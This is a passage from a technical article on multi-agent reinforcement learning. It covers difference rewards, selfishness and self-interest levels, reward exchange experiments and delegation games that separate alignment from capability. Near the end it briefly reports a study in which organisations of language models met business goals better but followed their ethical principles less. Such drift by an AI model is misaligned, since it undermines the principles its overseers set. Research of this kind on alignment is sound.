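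Four of these critics explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the team's total return. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and they ranked actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A single action changes the return much less than the random spread of the fire does, so a critic can predict totals accurately and still be wrong about the small differences that determine credit. Replaying the same random events removes that problem. When Moghaddasi let the two replays of a step draw different random events, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger than when they shared the same events.

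Even the exact version measured effects only one step ahead, so it gave no credit for a firebreak that would stop the fire later. Chen and colleagues state a similar limit for text-based agents, whose reruns are exact only if the record contains everything that affects what follows. Restoring the text does not undo a change the agent has made to a database or recall an email it has sent.

### Joint moves and poor equilibria

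Full factoredness guarantees that a best result for the system objective $G$ is an equilibrium, because no agent can improve $G$ from there by changing its own action. Other equilibria may also exist. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari claim only that when every agent's choice is the best response to the others, no single agent can raise $G$ by changing its action. Several agents changing together might still raise it.

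In the stag hunt from the opening section, for example, suppose both hunters receive difference rewards, with hunting hares as the default. If the other hunter goes after the stag, joining in raises total welfare from 4 to 8, so the hunter who joins in gets a reward of 4. If the other hunts hares, going after the stag alone lowers welfare from 6 to 4, for a reward of −2. Both hunting hares is therefore still an equilibrium, with a welfare of 6 instead of 8, so the coordination problem remains even though the degree of factoredness is 1 everywhere.

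Tasks that require several agents at once can also leave agents with no signal to learn from. If an observation counts only when three rovers make it together, a lone rover at the right spot gets a difference reward of zero, the same as a rover far away. Moghaddasi describes a variant called D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the team's score would change. With two copies added, the observation would count, so the lone rover gets credit for being at the right spot.

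Redundancy causes the opposite difficulty. When both answers in the router example are correct, each agent's contribution is zero, although the system would lose everything if both answers were removed. An agent's contribution therefore depends on which other agents are present. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact this way, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group.

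The degree of factoredness also depends only on how often a reward and the system objective change in the same direction, not on how much they change. A reward that agrees with the system objective on 99 trivial changes and opposes it on one disastrous change scores 0.99. The score also doesn't measure how close an agent is to choosing differently. In the four-agent game, the selfish payoff has a degree of factoredness of 0 both when the multiplier is 2 and contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, and when the multiplier is 3.9 and contributing lowers it by only 0.025.

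## How much weight on others makes cooperation worthwhile

One way to measure how close an agent is to cooperating is by how much it would have to care about the others' payoffs before cooperation became worthwhile. The selfishness level and the self-interest level both measure this, but in different units.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer give every agent a new objective, which is its own payoff plus a multiple $\alpha$ of total welfare:

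$$u_i + \alpha W.$$

The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha \ge 0$ at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. The new objectives add up to $(1 + \alpha n)W$, so the same outcomes remain best for the group.

To calculate the level, start from a best outcome and suppose that one agent switches to an action that pays it more. The appeal factor of the switch is

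$$\frac{\text{the agent's gain}}{\text{the loss of welfare}}.$$

The agent no longer gains from the switch once $\alpha$ reaches this ratio, so the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable switch. If a game has several best outcomes, the level is the smallest $\alpha$ that any of them needs. An outcome does not qualify if an agent can gain by switching from it to another best outcome, since that switch leaves welfare unchanged and stays profitable at every $\alpha$.

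When everyone contributes in the public goods game and one agent then keeps its unit, that agent gains $1 - k/n$ and welfare falls by $k - 1$. The selfishness level is therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - k/n}{k - 1}.$$

In a public goods game with four agents, the selfishness level is 0.5 for a multiplier of 2 and about 0.009 for a multiplier of 3.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 while the total falls by 1, from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2.

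The selfishness level depends only on switches away from the best outcome, not on how bad the outcome is if cooperation fails, so it gives no information about the price of anarchy. If mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gave each agent a payoff of 0.1 instead of 1, the selfishness level would still be 2.

Apt and Schäfer also study a prisoner's dilemma for $n$ players, in which each cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give a benefit $b$ to every other player. Its selfishness level is

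$$\frac{c}{b(n-1) - c}.$$

If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, the level is 1 for two players, 0.2 for four and 0.06 for ten. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the level instead rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8 over the same group sizes. The public goods game is a special case of this prisoner's dilemma, with $b = k/n$ and $c = 1 - k/n$, so the benefit to each recipient shrinks as the group grows. When $b$ is fixed, each extra player adds to the total benefit a cooperator provides. A larger group therefore makes cooperation harder only if each recipient benefits less.

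### Games with an infinite selfishness level

In some games no value of $\alpha$ is large enough. The payoffs in matching pennies always add up to zero, so adding a multiple of welfare changes nothing, and the game still has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. If the definition allows randomised equilibria, the level drops from infinity to 0.

The tragedy of the commons has an infinite level for a different reason. Each agent takes an amount $x_i$ of a shared resource and receives $x_i(1 - t)$, where $t$ is the total that all agents take. Welfare is $t(1-t)$, which is highest when $t$ is one half. From this peak, an agent that takes $\varepsilon$ more gains an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, but welfare falls by only $\varepsilon^2$. The appeal factor grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so for any finite $\alpha$ an agent still gains by taking some small extra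 amount. Apt and Schäfer find the same result for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce.

Concern for welfare still improves the outcome in the commons game. When four agents are selfish, they take a total of 0.8 in equilibrium and achieve 64 percent of the maximum welfare. When $\alpha$ is 2, they take 0.57 and achieve 98 percent. The selfishness level is infinite only because it requires exactly 100 percent of the maximum.

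In Bertrand competition, concern for joint profit does not help at all. Two firms set prices for the same product, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. Suppose both charge the price that maximises their joint profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the other nearly doubles its profit while joint profit barely changes, so no finite $\alpha$ deters it. The same is true at every lower price above cost, so the firms end up with no profit. (Welfare here covers only the two firms. Their customers are better off.) When a game's selfishness level is infinite, moderate concern for others may therefore achieve nearly all the possible welfare or none of it.

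### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a contract between agents that remain selfish. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, every agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ ends up with

$$s\,u_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} u_j.$$

This rule is called reward exchange. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which cooperation is every agent's best choice whatever the others do. It always lies between $1/n$, where all agents receive the same share of the total, and 1, where they need not share anything.

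In the four-agent public goods game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5, but the agent keeps only a share $s$ of its payoff, so it loses $0.5s$. The other three agents gain 1.5 in total, and each passes $(1-s)/3$ of its gain to the contributor, which receives $0.5(1-s)$. The loss and gain are equal at $s = 0.5$, which is the self-interest level. With a multiplier of $k$ and $n$ agents, the level is $k/n$. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 if it cooperates and $5s$ if it defects, so it can keep at most 0.6 of its reward for cooperation to be worthwhile. Against a defector, the limit is 0.8. The self-interest level is the lower of the two limits, 0.6.

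Although they come from different formulas, the two measures agree. At a selfishness level of 0.5, an agent in the public goods game gives a weight of 1.5 to its own payoff and 0.5 to each other agent's. At a self-interest level of 0.5, it keeps half of its own reward and receives one sixth of each other agent's. In both cases, it may value its own reward at most three times as much as another agent's. Whenever the same temptation decides both measures, they are related by

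$$s = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha n}.$$

Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level does not explain where the added reward comes from. But Apt and Schäfer show that dividing every new objective by $1 + \alpha n$ leaves the total reward as it was. In the four-agent game, this produces exactly the reward exchange with $s = 0.5$. They also convert their measure into other models of altruism. If an agent gives weight $1-\delta$ to its own payoff and $\delta$ to the sum of the others', for example, the requirement in the same game becomes $\delta = 0.25$. The ratio of three to one is the same in every version, which makes it easier to compare than any of the individual numbers:

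| Game | Selfishness level | Self-interest level | Highest value of own reward relative to another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 agents, multiplier 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Public goods, 4 agents, multiplier 3.9 | 0.009 | 0.975 | 117 |
| Public goods, 100 agents, multiplier 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| Public goods, 40 agents, multiplier 20 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 39 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

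With a multiplier of 2, going from 4 to 100 agents reduces the self-interest level, the share an agent can keep, from 50 percent to 2 percent. But the ratio of what an agent keeps to what it gives each other agent only falls from 3 to about 2. The self-interest level drops mostly because each agent must split what it gives away among 99 others instead of 3.

The choice between the selfishness level and the self-interest level matters, because each matched the change in cooperation in only one of Barcelo and Capraro's two experiments on group size. In their public goods game, people contributed more in groups of forty than in groups of four. The selfishness level fell from 0.5 to 0.026, while the self-interest level stayed at 0.5. In their prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with eleven players than with two. The self-interest level fell from 0.75 to 0.23, while the selfishness level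 stayed at 0.5.

### Equilibrium or dominance

The two measures can disagree because the self-interest level requires dominance, which is a stricter condition than equilibrium. For example, in one stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. The selfishness level is 0 because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium. The self-interest level is 2/3 because a hunter that keeps more than 2/3 of its payoff would still prefer hares if it expected the other to hunt them.

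The stag hunt from the opening section has no self-interest level. If both hunters hunt hares, their total payoff is 6, and it falls to 4 if one of them switches to the stag. So even hunters who share everything equally would both hunt hares if each expected the other to.

An equal exchange of rewards also cannot always achieve dominance. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total is highest when exactly two players cooperate. With reward exchange at $s = 3/5$, all three best outcomes are equilibria, but the players have no way to know which of them should defect. They can choose the defector in advance and tailor the transfers to that choice, but then at least one player can keep no more than 3/11 of its reward.

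### Transfers between unequal agents

Reward exchange makes every agent share equally with all the others, even with agents whose actions don't affect it. Willis and colleagues therefore define a general self-interest level, which lets each agent give different shares to different agents. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a share $t_{ij}$ of its reward and keeps a share $t_{ii}$, and the shares $t_{i1}, \ldots, t_{in}$ must add up to 1. The general self-interest level is the highest value the smallest $t_{ii}$ can take while cooperation is dominant for every agent. Standard linear programming software can find it.

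Two three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma illustrate the difference. In both, a player that defects earns 1 for itself, and a player that cooperates creates 3 for others. In the symmetrical version, the other two players get 1.5 each, while in the cyclical version, the next player in a ring gets all 3.

Under reward exchange, cooperation is worthwhile in either version only if each player keeps at most 3/5 of its reward. In the cyclical version, a defector keeps $s$ of the 1 it earns, while a cooperator gets back half of $1-s$ from the 3 it creates, and these amounts are equal when $s = 3/5$. But half of what each player gives away goes to a player that has no effect on it. If each player instead gives only to the player that can help it, giving 1/4 of its reward is enough. A cooperator then gets back 1/4 of the 3 it creates, which equals the 3/4 a defector keeps of the 1 it earns.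 The general self-interest level is therefore 3/4 in the cyclical version. It remains 3/5 in the symmetrical version, because each player depends equally on both of the others.

The advantage of targeted payments grows with the size of the ring. With 100 players, each player can keep only about 3 percent of its reward under reward exchange, but 75 percent under targeted payments. If every player affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step around the ring, the general level falls towards 3/7 as the ring grows. Targeting doesn't help when one central player deals with all the others, because that player must pay them all. It doesn't help in the four-agent public goods game either, because a contribution benefits all the others equally, so the general level there is also 0.5.

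The calculation becomes impractical for large groups because it must check every combination of actions. With 17 players, it took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

The transfers can also seem unfair. Suppose one player's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are three times the other's, so mutual cooperation pays 9 and 3. The richer player can keep at most half of its reward without being tempted to defect and must give the rest to the other player, which leaves both with 6. The richer player still does better than under mutual defection, which pays it 3, but it could reasonably ask for more. Willis and colleagues suggest paying any surplus to a third party, "the lawyer", who would return it only to players that cooperated.

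All of this assumes that the agents value a common currency equally and can make binding agreements. Even then, signing a contract is not always rational. In the game of chicken, a player that expects the other to cooperate anyway does better by defecting than by signing.

### Estimating the level for learning agents

In the games so far, each agent chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that in real dilemmas this choice extends over time, so cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of single actions. For example, picking an apple may be harmless or ruinous depending on how many remain. Nobody can write out a payoff table for every possible policy, so researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents.

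*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* does this in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents. The first is Commons Harvest, the orchard that collapsed when five or more selfish agents shared it. In Clean Up, seven agents also get a reward of 1 for each apple, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to whoever eats them; green ones, which give 2 divided among everyone; and blue ones, which give 3 divided among everyone except the eater.

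The agents learned separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training began with a single agent and added others one at a time, with each agent keeping all its reward. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered the share that agents kept in stages. An agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as another's in the first stage and the same as another's in the last. Each stage continued from the previous one and lasted 18 million time steps. This is a demanding test because the agents start out selfish. If they still learn to cooperate, cooperation is probably the only stable result at that level of sharing.

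They repeated the training with five random seeds. The estimate is the largest share at which total reward was not significantly below the best average, using Dunnett's test (which compares several groups with one reference group) and a threshold of $p = 0.1$. The average total rewards around the estimated levels were:

| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
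| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. These are well below the 0.5 of the public goods game, mainly because there are seven agents instead of four. An agent can value its own reward 2.5 to 3 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest and 2 to 2.5 times as much in Clean Up, compared with 3 times in the public goods game.

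The evidence that Clean Up is harder than Commons Harvest is weak. In Clean Up, the result at 0.29 was worse than the best result with a p-value of 0.06, so both environments would have had the same estimate under the more common threshold of 0.05. The drop at 0.33 in Commons Harvest was clearer ($p = 0.01$).

The estimates also depend on what the agents managed to learn. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never collected as many apples as a single agent alone. Even with a full team reward, they would have done better if six had stood aside while the seventh used the policy it had learned alone. The method can show when further sharing stops helping a particular learning algorithm, but not that the agents have reached the best possible result.

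As a check, the researchers trained new groups from policies that had never met other agents. Groups whose agents kept all their own reward failed to cooperate. Groups at the estimated level did best. They outperformed groups with a full team reward, probably because keeping more of its own reward helps an agent see the effect of its actions. Groups whose agents kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The level at which agents cooperate therefore depends partly on the policies they start training from.

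### Schelling diagrams and the mushroom game

The researchers also used Schelling diagrams to check whether the environments were social dilemmas. A Schelling diagram shows how the rewards one more agent would get from cooperating and from defecting change with the number of others who cooperate. For the four-agent public goods game, the diagram has two parallel rising lines, with the line for keeping the unit 0.5 above the line for contributing.

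To study learned behaviour, the researchers used one set of trained policies as cooperators and another as defectors, and ran 225 episodes for every mixture of the two. Commons Harvest followed the same pattern as the public goods game. An agent always got more reward by defecting, but each extra cooperator raised the total reward. Clean Up also met the conditions for a social dilemma. Its total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated, because at least two agents must clean together to reduce the pollution.

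Externality Mushrooms was not a social dilemma. Total reward was highest with one defector, agents generally did better by cooperating, and reward exchange did not improve the result. A green mushroom gives its eater a reward of only 0.4, compared with 1 for a red one, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Agents that eat green mushrooms therefore benefit later, when others eat the new ones. Agents trained with PPO did not learn about this delayed benefit when all five trained together from the start, and they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. They did learn about it when the group grew one agent at a time, since a green mushroom gives each agent more in a smaller group. The poor result without this gradual training was a failure to learn what was in each agent's own interest, although it looked like selfishness.

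A single pair of lines is enough only when the agents are interchangeable. For unequal agents, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions for a social dilemma separately for each agent, using that agent's own payoffs.

### Reward exchange in other environments

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested reward exchange in nine environments, including new versions of the three from Melting Pot. They varied how much another agent's reward counted compared with an agent's own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a team reward). On this scale, the public goods game requires a weight of 1/3. The table gives average returns for six of the environments:

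| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Coins is a useful check on the method because its incentives are easy to work out. Each of two agents earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. A weight of 0.5 on the other's reward therefore cancels the gain from taking such a coin. The agents indeed did poorly at a weight of 0.25 and achieved almost the best result at 0.5.

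Guo and colleagues report the smallest weight on others that achieves at least 95 percent of the best return. In Clean Up it was 0.5, which matches the lower end of the earlier estimate. A full team reward did much worse there, which they attribute to lazy agents and the difficulty of working out which actions helped. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or cooperate to mine more valuable gold, a weight of 0.25 was enough. Gift Refinement required a full team reward. Its agents can triple the value of their tokens by giving them away, but they have to trust others to do the same.

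The results for the orchard don't match so well. The earlier estimate for Commons Harvest corresponds to a weight of 0.33 to 0.4, but the agents in Harvest: Open reached only two thirds of the best return at a weight of 0.5. By the 95 percent rule they needed a full team reward, although they narrowly missed the cut-off with a weight of 0.75.

The Schelling diagrams differ too. In Harvest: Open, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, and had an incentive to defect only if some of them defected. Guo and colleagues call this incentive "fear". In Clean Up they found "greed", an incentive to defect when many others cooperate. Sharing also helped in their version of the mushroom game, where the regrowth rules are different and eating a mushroom freezes an agent for a while. The self-interest level therefore depends on the particular environment and learning method, and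 may not carry over to a similar game with the same name.

### Whether total reward is the right target

Both measures normally take the sum of all payoffs as the system objective, and a sum ignores who gets what. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace it with the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, a standard known as proportional fairness. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the payoffs, so a gain for an agent that has little counts for more than an equal gain for one that has a lot. Each agent's objective becomes

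$$\log u_i + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \log u_j.$$

In a two-player dilemma, let $R$ be the payoff from mutual cooperation, $T$ the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and $S$ the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If $T$ is greater than $R$, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

In the four-agent public goods game, the same reasoning gives a required weight of 0.26 on each of the other agents, compared with 0.33 under the plain sum. The weight is lower because the logarithm makes a loss to the others count more than an equal gain to the free-rider.

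Adding a constant to every payoff changes the logarithmic threshold but not the selfishness level or the self-interest level. The threshold is undefined for the prisoner's dilemma used here, in which $S$ is 0. It is 0.29 if every payoff is 1 higher and 0.55 if every payoff is 10 higher. As the constant grows, it approaches 2/3, the value under the plain sum. Anyone using the measure must therefore decide what counts as a payoff of zero.

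Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives in Clean Up with seven agents that all fully shared the objective. Agents trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode, and agents trained on the plain sum ate about 40. In the plain-sum group, only two agents harvested apples while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing. That group's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets almost everything, was near 0.8. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ under the fair objective, results were best at 0.7 and worst at 1, where the agents gave each other's payoffs full weight.

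No policy can achieve a higher total than the one that maximises it, so the agents trained on the plain sum must have failed to learn a good policy for that objective. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning than about the merits of the two objectives. Training was also short, at 300,000 time steps with episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that their method converges, that their main algorithm departs from its underlying theory, and that they should test more environments and stronger algorithms for the plain sum.

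Fairness can also be part of each agent's objective instead of the system's. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) gave agents both a weight on others' rewards and a preference for equal rewards. In versions of Clean Up and the orchard game, these agents collected more in total and shared it more equally than selfish agents or agents that only disliked inequality. The weight on others encouraged agents to contribute, and the preference for equality made the contributions mutual.

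Unequal roles are less of a problem if the agents actually transfer rewards to one another. In the earlier Clean Up experiment, one agent learned to clean the river full-time and picked no apples. Suppose each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, and the other six agents pick equal numbers of apples. The cleaner then receives 12.5 percent of all the apples, and each of the others gets about 14.6 percent. But if the designer uses the exchange only to compute training rewards and each agent keeps the apples it picks, the cleaner gets none.

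## Separating alignment from ability when agents act for others

Under the measures so far, an agent's payoff matters in itself. When an agent acts for a person, the person's outcome matters instead, and a bad outcome need not come from the agent's objective. A negotiating program that overpays may have the wrong objective or just too little skill. Sourbut and colleagues designed delegation games to distinguish these causes.

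A delegation game has equal numbers of principals and agents, and each principal leaves all decisions to one agent. Each joint action by the agents gives a separate payoff to every agent and every principal. The system objective is the principals' welfare, measured as their average payoff.

### Four causes of a bad result

In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, the passengers value the routes differently from the cars:

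| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway, beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beach road, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beach road, beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The passengers do best when the first car takes the beach road and the second takes the motorway. If each car follows its own objective, both take the motorway and the passengers get half as much.

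One problem is that the first car's objective differs from its passenger's. The car always prefers the motorway, but its passenger is better off on the beach road when the other car is on the motorway. This is a failure of individual alignment. If a car had the right objective but chose badly because it could not work out which route is faster, that would be a failure of individual capability.

The other two causes concern how the cars interact. Each car's objective is best met when it has the motorway to itself, and they cannot both have that, so their collective alignment is low. They would still earn a total of 8 instead of 6 by splitting up. If they fail to split up because they cannot communicate or make an agreement, they lack collective capability.

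Sourbut and colleagues call the causes within each principal-agent pair problems of control and those among the agents problems of cooperation. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a better objective won't help a car that cannot plan a route, and if the car's objective is wrong, better planning will make it take the wrong road more reliably.

### Individual alignment

To compare an agent's payoff $u_i$ with its principal's payoff $v_i$, one must first remove differences that have no effect on preferences. This takes two steps for each of them. Subtract a constant $c$, such as the average payoff over all outcomes, and then divide by the size $m$ of what remains:

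$$\tilde u_i = \frac{u_i - c(u_i)}{m\big(u_i - c(u_i)\big)}.$$

Two payoff functions that express the same preferences become identical after these steps. Individual alignment is then

$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac12\, m(\tilde v_i - \tilde u_i),$$

which is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

The size $m$ can be the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. In the order of the table, the first car's payoffs are 3, 6, 2 and 0. Subtracting their average, 2.75, leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75, with a size of 4.33. The passenger's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0, with a size of 1.41. After each list is divided by its size, the two are 1.53 apart, so the first car's individual alignment is 0.24. The second car's is 0.90. With this choice of $c$ and $m$, individual alignment equals $1 - \sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two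 payoffs. For the first car and its passenger, $r$ is −0.16.

Sourbut and colleagues' own worked example subtracts the midpoint of the range and measures size by the largest entry, which gives 0.33 and 0.83. This is easier to compute but can exaggerate disagreement. For example, payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 would score zero alignment with payoffs of 1, 1 and −1, although the preferences are not exact opposites. The Euclidean norm avoids this problem.

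If only the first car's objective changed to match its passenger's, that car would take the beach road, the second would stay on the motorway, and the passengers would get 10. Also raising the second car's alignment from 0.90 to 1 would be less reliable, because it would add an equilibrium in which the first car takes the motorway, the second takes the beach road, and the passengers get 6. Neither passenger would gain if their own car changed roads, so neither car would switch.

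### Collective alignment

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent whose objective is the welfare of the whole group. Write $c_i$ for the constant subtracted from agent $i$'s payoffs and $m_i$ for their size afterwards. The imaginary agent's objective and the resulting score are

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - c_i)}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\, m(\mu - \tilde u_i).$$

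The fraction in front of each distance gives more weight to agents with more at stake. The score is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences, and it is 0 in a zero-sum game, where $\mu$ is zero.

In the four-agent public goods game, all the agents have payoffs of the same size, and the payoffs of any two agents are uncorrelated when all sixteen joint actions are weighted equally. Each normalised payoff is therefore at a distance of $\sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.87$ from $\mu$, and collective alignment is about 0.13. In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance is 0.92 and collective alignment is about 0.08.

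These two scores are similar, but scores from groups of different sizes are hard to compare because the score for unrelated agents falls as the group grows. For $n$ agents whose payoffs are unrelated and equal in size, the score is $1 - \sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, or 0.29 for two agents, 0.13 for four and 0.005 for 100. The agents in the public goods game score exactly what four unrelated agents would. The prisoner's dilemma score is well below the 0.29 of two unrelated agents, which reflects real conflict.

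The measure also applies to the principals, here the cars' passengers. The two passengers have a collective alignment of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for the two cars. Both passengers like the same outcome best, so their conflict doesn't hurt either of them if the cars choose that outcome. Their score is below 1 because they disagree about the other three outcomes.

### Individual and collective capability

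Individual capability is how far an agent's payoff lies from the lowest toward the highest it could get, given what the other agents do. An agent halfway between the two has a capability of 0.5, and one that always plays a best response has a capability of 1. In the public goods game, contributing is an agent's worst response and keeping its unit is the best, so an agent that pursues its own payoff but contributes 30 percent of the time has a capability of 0.7. The measure covers any kind of mistake because it depends only on the payoff, not on how the agent reached its decision.

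Collective capability compares the agents' welfare with what they would get without cooperating. Let $w_\star$ be the highest possible average payoff of the agents and $w_0$ their average payoff at the worst Nash equilibrium, the same gap that the price of anarchy expresses as a ratio. Let $w_\epsilon$ be the worst average they can reach when each makes mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. The agents have a collective capability of CC if they achieve at least

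$$w_\epsilon + \mathrm{CC}\,(w_\star - w_0).$$

If the four agents make no individual mistakes, then $w_\epsilon$ and $w_0$ are both 1 and $w_\star$ is 2. Agents that always achieve an average of 1.75, the result of three contributions, have a collective capability of 0.75.

But each of those three contributors gives up 0.5, so an observer who saw only this behaviour would estimate their individual capability at zero. The two measures need separate evidence about how the agents act alone and how they act together.

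Collective capability doesn't depend on how the agents cooperate, whether through promises, communication, norms or institutions. If one instead added these means to the game as extra actions, four agents that could sign binding contracts would no longer face a public goods dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues reject this approach because it mixes the agents' ability to cooperate with the agreement between their objectives. Their own approach keeps the two apart but explains less, because a shortfall in collective capability shows only how far the group's result fell below the best one.

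### A bound on what the principals lose

The main theorem combines the measures into a limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their highest possible average payoff and the one they get:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R.$$

The sum covers disagreement between agents and their principals, where $\hat m_i$ is the size of principal $i$'s payoffs. $K$ depends on the choice of norm and is 1 for the Euclidean norm. The square brackets contain the agents' own shortfall, first from individual mistakes and then from failing to cooperate, and $r^*$ converts this shortfall into the principals' units. The remainder $R$ covers differences in how the agents and the system objective weigh different people. With a suitable $r^*$, $R$ is zero if those weights match or if the agents' collective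 alignment is 1.

When the agents in the public goods game have exactly their principals' payoffs, only the cooperation term is left, and it equals $1 - \mathrm{CC}$. If the agents don't cooperate at all, each principal loses 1, which is the loss when nobody contributes.

The bound is much less useful for the two cars. When both take the motorway, it allows an average loss of about 4.3, but the actual loss is 2.5, and even the worst outcome in the game is 3.5 below the best.

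Individual mistakes need a separate term because they can compound. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. Choosing A pays an agent 1 if the other also chooses A and 0.01 if not. Choosing B pays 0.009 if the other also chooses B and nothing otherwise. Choosing C always pays nothing. A is always the best choice. If both choose B, each gets 90 percent of the most it could have gotten given the other's choice, but less than 1 percent of what each would get if both chose A. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist for mistakes of any size above zero.

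### Good alignment with bad results

Even when principals control their agents perfectly, the agents can reach a bad equilibrium. In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each principal has a flawless agent with exactly the principal's preferences, both agents defect. Each principal then gets 0.98 less than under mutual cooperation, which is 98 percent of the distance between the worst and best payoffs. Shrinking the 0.01 gaps between payoffs relative to that distance brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

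The running example shows how little individual alignment can reveal about the result. Suppose four people each send an agent to play the public goods game, and compare three rewards for those agents:

| Agents' reward | Individual alignment | Collective alignment of agents | Contributors in equilibrium | Payoff to each principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own principal's payoff | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
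| Total welfare | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 0.13 | 0.13 | 4 | 2 |

In the table, perfectly aligned agents give every principal the worse result. Agents with difference rewards, which pay 1 for contributing and 0 otherwise, score only 0.13 on both kinds of alignment but get the best result. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The table shows that this can be true only of guaranteeing good outcomes in every game, because a particular game may turn out well without all four problems being solved.

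A designer who controls all four agents can give them difference rewards, but the principals have no reason to choose such agents for themselves. A principal who replaces a contributing agent with a selfish one gets 2.5 instead of 2. The principals therefore face the same dilemma when they choose their agents. Economists study this as strategic delegation, which Sourbut and colleagues leave aside.

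*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar gap between individual language models and groups of them. It describes an experiment in which researchers built single-model systems and multi-model organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for its models. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. The paper concludes that developers have to establish alignment again at each level of organisation.

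Near-perfect collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims differ, the traveller with the lower claim receives that amount plus 2, and the other receives the same amount minus 2. If the claims are equal, both travellers receive the amount they claimed. When all pairs of claims are equally likely, the travellers' collective alignment is about 0.92, because both payoffs depend mostly on the lower claim.

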